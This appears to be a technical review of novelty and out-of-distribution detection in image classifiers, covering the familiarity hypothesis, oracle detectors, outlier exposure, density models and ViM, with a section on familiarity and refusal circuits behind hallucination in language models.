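*Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes a cat that wore goggles continuously for two weeks and saw mostly one orientation. Orientations within 22.5 degrees of that one, a quarter of the full range, took up 69% of its primary visual cortex. In *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, the experienced orientation could dominate almost completely if the two weeks began before the age of about four weeks, but the effect was far smaller if they began at about seven weeks.

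How well the cats could see is harder to establish. According to *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods*, a researcher's account of his own work, the early tests required cats at least four months old and took another three months or more, so the animals may have recovered some of their sight by then.

The analogy therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Dietterich and Guyer draw from it. A visual system represents poorly what it has not experienced, but it may still represent it to some extent. The comparison is also loose, because kittens are born with some selectivity, while networks usually start from random weights. The orientation of a line is also a very basic property, and a network trained on photographs has processed lines at every angle. A network shown its first teapot is more like a cat raised in an ordinary house that comes across one, because the teapot is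 a new combination of lines, curves and textures that the network can already detect.

### Two questions about the features

Premise 4 combines two questions that experiments can separate. The first is whether the features of novel images differ at all from those of known images. The second is whether a detector can find that difference, if it exists, without examples of novel images.

The first question has an exact standard. Of all possible scores based on the features $z$, the one with the highest AUROC is the likelihood ratio

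$$s^*(z) = \log\frac{p(z\mid\text{novel})}{p(z\mid\text{known})}$$

which compares how common the features $z$ are among novel and known images. If even this score has an AUROC of 0.5, the features hold no information about novelty.

The second question is difficult because known images provide only the denominator, so any practical detector has to make an assumption about the numerator. Using the max logit amounts to assuming that novel images give weak support to every known class, while the Mahalanobis score amounts to assuming that they can depart from the class means in any direction.

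Nobody knows the numerator in practice, but with labelled novel images researchers can train an oracle detector to approximate $s^*$.

### Oracles on small photographs

Garrepalli (2022) introduced this method in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, while working with Dietterich. He also gives a reason to expect the features to hold little information about novelty. Naming one of $K$ classes takes about $\log_2 K$ bits (less than three for six classes), so a classifier could in principle discard everything else.

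He trained ResNet-34 networks on six classes of CIFAR-10, holding out the other four as novel, and on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, holding out the other 20. The oracle was a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. He trained it on the network's features for equal numbers of novel images and images from the known classes that the network had not trained on, then tested it on other images of both kinds.

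To estimate what the same architecture could do if its training data included the novel classes, he trained a second set of networks on all the classes and fitted oracles to their features as well. He also trained some networks to both classify an image and reconstruct it from $z$. The reconstruction task penalises the network for discarding details that classification does not need.

| Known data | Training task | Max logit | Oracle, trained on known classes | Oracle, trained on all classes |
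|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | classify | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | classify and reconstruct | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify and reconstruct | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

The last two column headings refer to the network's training, not the oracle's, since every oracle was trained on novel images. Garrepalli tried two forms of oracle, one that only separates known from novel images and one that also classifies the known images. The table gives the better result for each network.

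These networks can therefore represent what they were not trained on. The oracle and the max logit used the same features from an ordinary classifier, but the oracle's AUROC was 0.129 higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.086 higher on CIFAR-100. General-purpose outlier detectors failed to find this information. One that compares how crowded an image's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' neighbourhoods are had an AUROC of 0.443 on CIFAR-10 and 0.441 on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing.

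The reconstruction task is the best evidence against calling the limit "inherent". On CIFAR-10 it raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, although the network trained on no novel images. The max logit's AUROC rose by only 0.011, which is less than the uncertainty in the figures. The features had become more informative about novel classes, but the logits did not reflect this.

The CIFAR-100 results also weaken the inevitability argument. Adding the novel classes to the training data raised the ordinary classifier's oracle score only from 0.803 to 0.822, so most of the shortfall had another cause. These networks classified only about 56% of the known images correctly, so their features may have been poor. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a novel image is more likely to share features with one of them, and that the shared features may then overwhelm the novel ones.

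None of this refutes premise 4, because an oracle can succeed using only weak activations. Garrepalli also trained his oracle on the novel classes he tested it on, so it could succeed by recognising ships, for example, without finding anything that ships share with other novel classes.

A more direct test would use the part of the feature vector that the classifier ignores. With six known classes, the six logits depend on at most six directions in the 512-dimensional space of $z$. In any other direction $u$, where $w_k \cdot u = 0$ for every class, a change leaves all the logits as they were:

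$$w_k\cdot(z+u) + b_k = w_k\cdot z + b_k$$

The handle feature with zero weights was the simplest case of such a direction, and this network has at least 506 of them. They carry no evidence for or against any known class, so an oracle that worked well on them alone would be using something other than the absence of familiar features, as the hypothesis defines it. Garrepalli did not test an oracle on these directions alone.

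### Finding the relevant directions

Li and colleagues trained oracles for four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Each oracle is a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the features. Even after training on labelled novel images, the oracles could not clearly separate known from novel images on the harder datasets.

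They then looked for the reasons why the Mahalanobis score falls short of a perfect AUROC of 1. If $A_M$ is its AUROC, $A_S$ its AUROC with only the most relevant directions and $A_O$ the AUROC of the oracle, the shortfall splits into three parts:

$$1-A_M = \underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_S-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_O-A_S)}_{\text{other}}$$

To select the relevant directions, they pooled the features of known and novel images and found the directions in which the pooled features varied most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC on those novel images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

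An invented example shows how irrelevant directions can hide a clear sign of novelty. A network has $d$ independent features, each with a variance of 1 around its class mean. Teapots differ from the nearest known class only in the handle feature, which is higher by $\delta = 4$ standard deviations. This adds $\delta^2 = 16$ to a teapot's average squared distance, but the other features make the distance of every image fluctuate. For large $d$, the AUROC is approximately

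$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. With 1,000 features the AUROC is about 0.60, and with 32 it is about 0.88. With the handle feature alone it is above 0.99. The network represents the handle equally well in all three cases.

However, the designer has to know that handles matter to pick out the handle feature, and a detector restricted to handles will miss a novel object that has none. Li and colleagues found that, in the smaller of the two transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

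Some methods try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only known images. Li and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet-OOD, and neither improved more than negligibly on the plain Mahalanobis score with the transformers they tested. Known images can still help a little. Normalising the feature vectors improved the Mahalanobis score in most of the networks that Müller and Hein tested, though it removes only one irrelevant quantity, the length of the vector.

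### Whether an oracle sets an upper limit

The best possible score $s^*$ is a weighted sum of the features only in special cases, such as when known and novel features both follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the oracle's error as irreducible for every method that uses the features. For example, suppose that a single feature is close to −3 for one known class, close to 3 for another and close to 0 for novel images. Any linear score based on this feature has an AUROC of about 0.5, but the distance from zero separates known from novel images perfectly.

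This example resembles the plots in which novel images lie in the middle with the known classes around them. If the features can't be negative, a linear oracle can detect weak activation by adding them up. But many transformers have negative features, and in those models a linear oracle could miss some of the signal that the familiarity hypothesis describes.

A random forest does not have this limitation, but its result depends on how the researcher sets it up. On the CIFAR-10 network that also reconstructed images, Garrepalli's two forms of oracle had AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.851 with the same features. An oracle's success therefore proves that the features hold information, but an oracle may fail only because it is the wrong type or had too few examples. Neither group's oracle covers the earlier layers, which improved the Mahalanobis score when Lee and colleagues added them.

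The linear oracle still works well as a practical yardstick. Li and colleagues compared it with six ordinary scores on networks of many sizes, and it always outperformed all six.

### Eighty extra classes

Dietterich and Guyer's third prediction is that extra training classes would improve both classification and detection by making the features more specific. A classifier that only has to distinguish dogs from cars and planes can rely on fur. If it also has to distinguish dogs from cats and rabbits, it needs other features, such as the shape of the muzzle. A bear, as a novel class, then has fewer of the features the classifier uses to identify dogs.

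To test the prediction, they randomly chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, and repeated this five times. The novelty score was the max logit over the ten known classes only, so a high logit for one of the 80 extra classes did not count as familiarity.

Adding the extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, a gain of more than three times the standard deviation between runs. In the ordinary network, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images. With the extra classes, five of the 384 features were active on at most 2%. Many features had become more specialised, as Dietterich and Guyer expected, though 20 were active on at least 70% of the images.

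The results did not support another possibility they had considered, that more varied training might help the features represent novel objects themselves. Average activation rose from 0.34 to 0.51, but novel images still activated fewer features than known ones and made fewer large contributions to the logits.

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 0.588 on the network with extra classes is only weak evidence for premise 4. The AUROC could be this low because the features hold no sign of novelty, or because too many of the 384 features are irrelevant, as in the handle example. An oracle could have distinguished these explanations, but Dietterich and Guyer did not train one on this network.

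The extra classes were also unusually helpful. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into sets of five related ones, such as five kinds of tree, so training on the 80 extra classes taught the network something about close relatives of nearly every novel class. Extra classes from an unrelated source might help less.

This result seems to conflict with Garrepalli's, because his oracles reached only 0.80 to 0.83 even though his networks trained on 80 classes. But the tasks differ in how many classes count as known. In Dietterich and Guyer's test, a novel image is mistaken for a known one only if it resembles one of ten classes, while in Garrepalli's it could resemble any of 80. Training on more classes may therefore improve the features, while treating more classes as known may make the task harder.

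### Larger networks and broader training data

Pretraining on a large collection of images extends the same remedy. Li and colleagues examined 12 networks, from a small ResNet to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels on images from the internet. Detection improved with scale. On ImageNet-OOD, the max logit's FPR95 fell from 80% with a ResNet-50 to 45% with the largest DINOv2.

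Even in the largest network, though, the linear oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. Li and colleagues conclude that as networks grow, they are extremely slow to learn features that distinguish these novel classes. A large gap also remained between the best ordinary score and the oracle, and selecting the relevant directions closed much of it. So even large networks lacked some of the features needed to separate the images, and the ordinary scores did not make full use of the features that were there.

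The features may not account for all of the remaining 5%. An ImageNet photograph can contain objects outside the 1,000 known classes, so its features may legitimately resemble those of a novel image. The figure's reliability as an upper limit on what a better network could achieve also depends on how good the linear oracle is.

Results from training at scale also cannot settle the inevitability argument, because training data of this size probably include many of the classes that the test treats as novel. The data used to pretrain the ImageNet-21K networks certainly did, and those networks detected novelty better, as Dietterich and Guyer would predict. A fair test of scale would remove the novel classes from the pretraining data, as Lang and colleagues did in a smaller experiment by training from scratch.

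### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure, which Dietterich helped to develop, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on sample outliers. These outliers need no class labels. With $f(x)$ for the network's output and $u$ for the uniform distribution over the $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

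where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers.

It might seem that this would teach the network to detect new things, but the learning signal for a single outlier shows that the change is less direct. For feature $j$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k\Big(p_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)w_{jk}$$

If all the weights of the handle feature are zero, its signal is zero, just as in ordinary training. The loss rewards equal logits, which the network can produce by weakening the features that favour one class. For example, the fur feature should stop responding to a furry outlier. Outlier exposure can therefore improve detection while the final layer still detects the absence of familiar features.

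The earlier layers may work differently. They could suppress the fur feature on a teapot with a furry cover by detecting the spout and subtracting that response from the fur response. The features $z$ would then show only that the fur feature is inactive, although the spout caused this. Dietterich and Guyer's decomposition of the logit could not reveal the cause, because it starts from $z$.

When Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, it did not improve detection of handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from the small photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on the known classes also fell, on ordinary images as well as altered ones. The digit result is another example of the difficulty with the relevant directions, since directions that separate known images from one kind of novelty may not separate them from another.

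### How much of the strong reading survives

Dietterich and Guyer overstate their case about networks with the word "inherent". Reconstruction made the features more informative about novel classes without using any images of them, and even ordinary classifiers keep more information than their logits use. Premise 1 correctly describes what training rewards, but training does not remove all other information.

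Nobody has yet shown that premise 4 is false, because all these oracles may have relied on patterns of weak activation. A decisive test would train an oracle on some novel classes, using only directions that no known class uses, and measure it on other novel classes. A high AUROC would mean that those directions hold a general sign of novelty. This seems unlikely for at least one transformer, because Li and colleagues' directions failed to transfer between datasets.

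The modest reading does not depend on whether a network can represent what it was not trained on. The strong reading still holds for detectors but not for networks, because a network's features can contain information about a novel class, but images of known classes are not enough to locate it.

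## Familiarity signals in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It faces a problem similar to novelty detection when someone asks about a person or fact that its training text barely covered, although it has no list of known classes. It can decline to answer or produce a fluent wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In the terms used for image classifiers, answering without the facts is a missed novelty, and declining a question the model could have answered is a false novelty.

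### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names. They built a copy of the network from sparse features, many of which represent a recognisable concept, and mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. They then tested the map by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

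Their first example is Michael Batkin, a name that the model does not recognise. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user in a chat asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, a later stage of training that discourages guessing in conversations. The apology comes about in four steps:

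1. Features that fire on almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. The parts of a name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
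4. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

For Michael Jordan all four steps occur, and the model says basketball. For Batkin the last two do not, and the default stands.

A toy version shows how close this is to a novelty score. Let $k$ be the strength of the known-entity features, $u$ that of the unknown-name features and $r$ that of the "can't answer" features, with invented weights:

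$$u=\max(0,\;1-k),\qquad r=1+u-k$$

The first 1 is the push from the presence of a name, and the second is the push from the chat setting. The model declines if $r$ is positive. For Batkin, $k=0$ and $r=2$, while for Jordan, $k=3$ and $r=-2$. Because $r$ is positive exactly when $k$ is below 1, the circuit acts as a threshold on familiarity, like the one applied to the max logit. But fine-tuning builds this threshold into the network, whereas engineers set a classifier's threshold after training.

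Lindsey and colleagues do not discuss the familiarity hypothesis in their account of the circuit, so the comparison is this report's. It holds up well in the Batkin case, where the model apologises because it does not recognise him, not because his name is odd.

The interventions mostly agree with the chart. Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts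 they tried.

### Familiar names with missing facts

When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing these known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline. In the toy version, Karpathy might have $k=1.2$, which gives $r=-0.2$ and a wrong answer.

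This is similar to a novelty detector accepting a wolf as a dog. The circuit responds to familiarity with the person, which doesn't guarantee that the model can supply the particular fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues doubt whether the circuit does more than guess plausibly, from the names involved, which questions the model can answer.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this kind of failure on a larger scale by giving two open models 12,293 fill-in questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each answer, they blocked the connections through which the model reads the subject's name and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated one otherwise. Their example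 of an associated hallucination is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then tried to separate wrong answers from correct ones using either a simple number or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

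| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes are a kind of oracle detector because they were trained on labelled wrong answers, but they still separated associated hallucinations poorly from correct answers. The activations mostly reflect whether the model is using what it has stored about the subject, which it does in both cases.

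Part of the contrast comes from the labels, since Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups by how much the answer depended on the name, but this definition did not guarantee the other differences. The subject's activations were about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% weaker in the middle layers for unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of all wrong answers for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 29% for those with the most. A familiarity signal is therefore least useful for the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

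Training the model to decline questions had the same limit. After training on examples of unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It declined about as many (29.5%) of the questions it had previously answered correctly, which added many false novelties.

However, not every hallucination is a failure to detect novelty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulations from semantic illusions. Confabulations persist however the model is run and probably reflect absent or inaccessible memory. In a semantic illusion, the model gives a wrong answer but can give the right one when the question is rephrased, or even when it is asked again in the same words. The fact is then not novel to the model, so a perfect novelty detector would not help.

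### Features for known and unknown entities

The unknown-name features in Haiku suggest that a network may also represent unfamiliarity itself. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They first posted the work in November 2024, four months before the Haiku study, which builds on it. Like Cheang and colleagues, they do not cite Dietterich and Guyer.

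They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about the attributes of each, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. With sparse autoencoders trained on the model's layers, they recorded which sparse features were active on the last token of each name. The score of feature $j$ as a sign of unfamiliarity is

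$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities in each group on which the feature is active. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it had to work for players and songs alike. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

The unknown-entity feature fired on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature fired.

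| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features responded in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature failed to activate on a quarter to a half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, which would explain part of this.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. For example, the unmodified model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. With the feature added at moderate strength, it answered that it had no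 access to such details. The same intervention also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

Boosting the known-entity feature had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. In Haiku, however, boosting several known-answer features was enough to produce a hallucination. One feature probably captures only part of what makes an entity familiar. The main interventions were strong, about twice the length of the activation vector they changed, but adding random features at the same strength provided a baseline.

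The features also affect how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads, which copy information between positions, carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

Token predictability alone can't explain the features, even though famous names are easier to complete. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 between the features and token predictability in all three models.

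### Whether the unknown-entity feature is a positive signal

A feature that fires when an entity is unfamiliar could be the positive sign of novelty that premise 4 rules out, or it could be an inverted familiarity signal. In the toy circuit, for example, $u$ is 1 for Batkin and 0 for Jordan, but it is just the inverse of the familiarity strength $k$. The steering experiments of Ferrando and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because steering shows only a feature's effects.

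One could settle the question by splitting the input to the unknown-entity feature, much as Dietterich and Guyer split the logit. If $a_j$ is the effect of an earlier feature $j$ on it, and $\bar f_j$ the average activation of that feature on each group of names, then to a first approximation

$$\bar u^{\text{unknown}}-\bar u^{\text{known}}=\sum_j a_j\left(\bar f_j^{\text{unknown}}-\bar f_j^{\text{known}}\right)$$

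A general feature for first names is active in both groups and cancels out. If most of the difference comes from familiar features with negative $a_j$ being inactive for unfamiliar names, the signal reflects missing familiarity. If it comes from features with positive $a_j$ that respond to something in the unfamiliar name, the signal reflects novelty. As a check, turning off every known-entity feature on the Jordan question should raise the unknown-name signal to Batkin's level if missing familiarity is the whole cause, and only part of the way otherwise.

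None of the studies discussed here carries out the full split. The closest existing result is the Karpathy case, where inhibiting the known-answer and known-entity features raised the unknown-name features. This favours missing familiarity as the explanation, but the result comes from a single prompt with strong interventions, and the tokens of an unfamiliar name also contribute directly to the unknown-name features.

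Two other findings give indirect and conflicting evidence. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones, as expected if they track how familiar a concept is but have no separate signal that it was made up. However, an informal replication posted online, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that unfamiliar names activated more features than familiar ones in all five pairs tested, for example 7,035 for Batkin against 5,804 for Jordan. Novel images in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 test showed the opposite pattern. The extra features need not represent unfamiliarity, because a name that refers to nobody in particular may leave many continuations possible, and the post reports no intervention on those features.

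### Models with a different default

The same post found no default refusal in Gemma 2 2B, as expected for a version not fine-tuned for chat, and found that recognition was spread over thousands of features. Removing the 4,697 features active for Jordan but not for Batkin cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing equally many random features lowered it about as much. Adding the Jordan features to the Batkin prompt at double strength made basketball the top prediction. The added features probably include some for basketball itself, which weakens this last result as evidence about familiarity.

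Even models tuned to answer questions differ in whether they decline by default when a name is unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that refusals were frequent for groups of little-recognised names and close to zero for universally recognised ones. But only some of the models it tested often declined. The others always wrote a confident-looking biography, so unfamiliarity had no visible effect on whether they answered.

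Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, the reverse of the pattern found in Haiku and Gemma. Of 784 questions, it answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features and found one that was active on every refusal and produced its opening word, but none that marked wrong answers. The search covered one layer, and the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

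Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku and Gemma because the model declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. This is weak evidence that it uses the same circuit. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so a rule of declining questions with recent dates would produce the same figure without checking familiarity.

Qwen3-1.7B seems to follow a rule of declining questions that mention a recent year. All of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and most opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. The presence of a recent year is a sign that the model may not know the answer, and fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to it, but it covers only one kind of novelty. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, the model never declined and was wrong about two thirds of the time. One asked who won Best Actor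 at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, and the model confidently named the wrong man.

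## Methods that look for positive signs of novelty

A score detects novelty directly if it rises because an image contains something new. One way to check this is to add a new part to a familiar object while leaving all the familiar evidence in place. Suppose the three-feature network also has the handle feature, which has no weight for any class. An ordinary dog has the features (3, 0, 0, 0), and a dog in a harness with a handle has (3, 0, 0, 3). The max logit fails the test because it is 6 for both.

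The opposite check weakens the familiar evidence and adds nothing new. A faint photograph of a dog might have the features (1.5, 0, 0, 0). A detector of new content would give it the same score as the ordinary dog, but the faint photograph's max logit falls to 3. Outlier exposure and larger training sets can improve detection without changing the result of either check, because the score still adds up evidence for known classes.

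### Regions that contain something unrecognised

Dietterich and Guyer end their paper with a proposal of their own. They suggest training a detector of generic "interesting image content" and looking for regions where it fires but few learned features do. Such a region may hold a novel object. They give no formula, but one way to write the idea is

$$\text{novelty}(r) = I(r)\cdot\max\big(0,\;\bar n - n(r)\big)$$

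where $I(r)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how likely region $r$ is to contain an object of any kind, $n(r)$ is the number of features active there, and $\bar n$ is the number expected for a known object.

With $\bar n = 10$, as in their CIFAR-10 count, a teapot with $I=0.9$ and 6 active features would score 3.6. A blank wall with $I=0.05$ and 1 active feature would score 0.45, although the max logit would rate the wall as very novel. The proposal also handles a teapot beside a dog, because it counts active features separately in each region.

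Only one of this score's two factors, $I(r)$, is a positive sign of novelty. It rises because something is present, whereas the other rises because familiar features are missing. The score would therefore still wrongly flag a dog half hidden by a wall as novel. It would also treat a wolf, or a creature with a dog's parts rearranged, as known, because either would activate the expected number of features.

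It is difficult to learn $I(r)$ without tying it to the known classes, because ordinary object detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, removed the classification task and trained their detector only to estimate how well a candidate box fits the position and shape of some labelled object. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, instead used the detector's own guesses during training, giving the label "unknown" to regions that it judged to be objects but that overlapped no labelled one. Their network therefore has an output that rises for unknown objects, which is closer to a positive sign of novelty than a count of missing features is.

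Both methods learn what an object looks like from known objects, so they will probably miss novelty that has no clear outline, such as an oil spill on a road. They would draw a box around a creature whose parts had been rearranged, but they would not flag it as novel.

Segmentation methods, which label every pixel, often do not use $I(r)$. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) look for unexpected obstacles on roads by computing the max logit at each pixel and adjusting it for the typical max logit of the predicted class. This locates the obstacle, but the evidence is still a lack of familiar features.

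### Density models

A density model learns from known images how probable any image is, and a detector flags the improbable ones. In principle, this method can detect positive signs of novelty, because a harness handle that never occurs in the training images should make a photograph of a dog less probable even if the dog is ordinary.

In practice, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, models trained on CIFAR-10 can rate house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Part of the reason is that house numbers are plainer pictures. Suppose that a model treats the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A plainer image whose values have a variance of 0.25 then gets a log density that is higher by

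$$\frac{3072\,(1-0.25)}{2} = 1152$$

on average, whatever it shows.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) studied the problem in normalizing flows, which turn images into simple random numbers through reversible steps. They found that the structure of these networks leads them to learn how neighbouring pixels are related rather than what the picture shows. Li and colleagues report a similar failure in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. They scored images by the denoising loss of a model already trained on ImageNet. This loss approximates how improbable an image is. The model did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

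A better density model would not necessarily solve this. In the example from Li and colleagues, known numbers are centred on 0 and novel ones on 2. A model that matches the known inputs exactly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean at −10 fits the known inputs much worse but reaches 0.921, because it flags large numbers and the novel numbers tend to be larger.

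They found the same conflict with real features. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet images, then moved its covariance step by step towards one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. The fit to known images got worse at each step, and detection of ImageNet-OOD got better. Among normalizing flows trained on photographs of celebrities, those with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

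Density also depends on distinctions that may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues imagine training images of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the breeds gives any dog a much higher novelty score than any cat. This difference doesn't help someone who wants to find animals other than dogs and cats.

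Some researchers instead measure typicality by checking whether an image resembles the bulk of the training data in some overall property. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the most probable point is the origin, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt d$ away from it. A detector that checks a vector's length flags the origin, but one that checks the average of the vector's entries accepts the origin, since that average is close to 0 for ordinary samples too. The designer's choice of property therefore determines which kinds of novelty the detector finds.

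Another option is to assume a distribution for the novel images as well. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive how a detector should reshape each feature under different assumptions. If the novel features are Gaussian and the method strongly favours simple features, the best function flattens large values, much as ReAct does. If extreme values are more common, the best function sets small values to zero.

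Their practical method uses a seven-parameter function that can take any of these shapes and is tuned on sample novel images. On near-novel ImageNet data, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.782. But the method applies the same function to every feature, so it cannot single out handles, and the energy score computed afterward still measures support for the known classes.

Rearranged objects would be hard to detect with density models that rely on neighbouring pixels. Moving a dog's ear to its tail leaves pixels with the same neighbours except at the edges of the moved part. A model of whole images could in principle detect the wrong arrangement, but it would have to learn the usual one from the training photographs.

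### Activity that known images leave unexplained

A simpler approach is to look for activity in $z$ that known images rarely produce. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is a 2022 method that does this. It finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most, and splits a new image's features into a part along those directions and a remainder $z^\perp$, called the residual. It then treats the length of the residual as the logit of an extra class:

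$$\ell_0 = \alpha\,\|z^\perp\|, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0}+\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones, and a high score means novel.

In the toy network, suppose that known images vary in fur, wheels and wings but never activate the handle feature, and that $\alpha$ is 2. The ordinary dog has no residual and scores 0.002. The dog in the harness has a residual of length 3, which gives the extra class a logit of 6, equal to the dog logit, and raises the score to 0.50. This picture isn't missing any familiar features, so the increase is a positive sign of novelty. The score also depends on the ordinary logits, so it rises slightly for the faint dog, to 0.05.

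The residual works only if known images barely activate the handle feature. If the known classes include suitcases and cups, handles are one of the directions in which the training images vary, so the residual excludes them. The wolf would have almost no residual because dogs share its patterns, and the rearranged creature would have none because its features are the same as a dog's.

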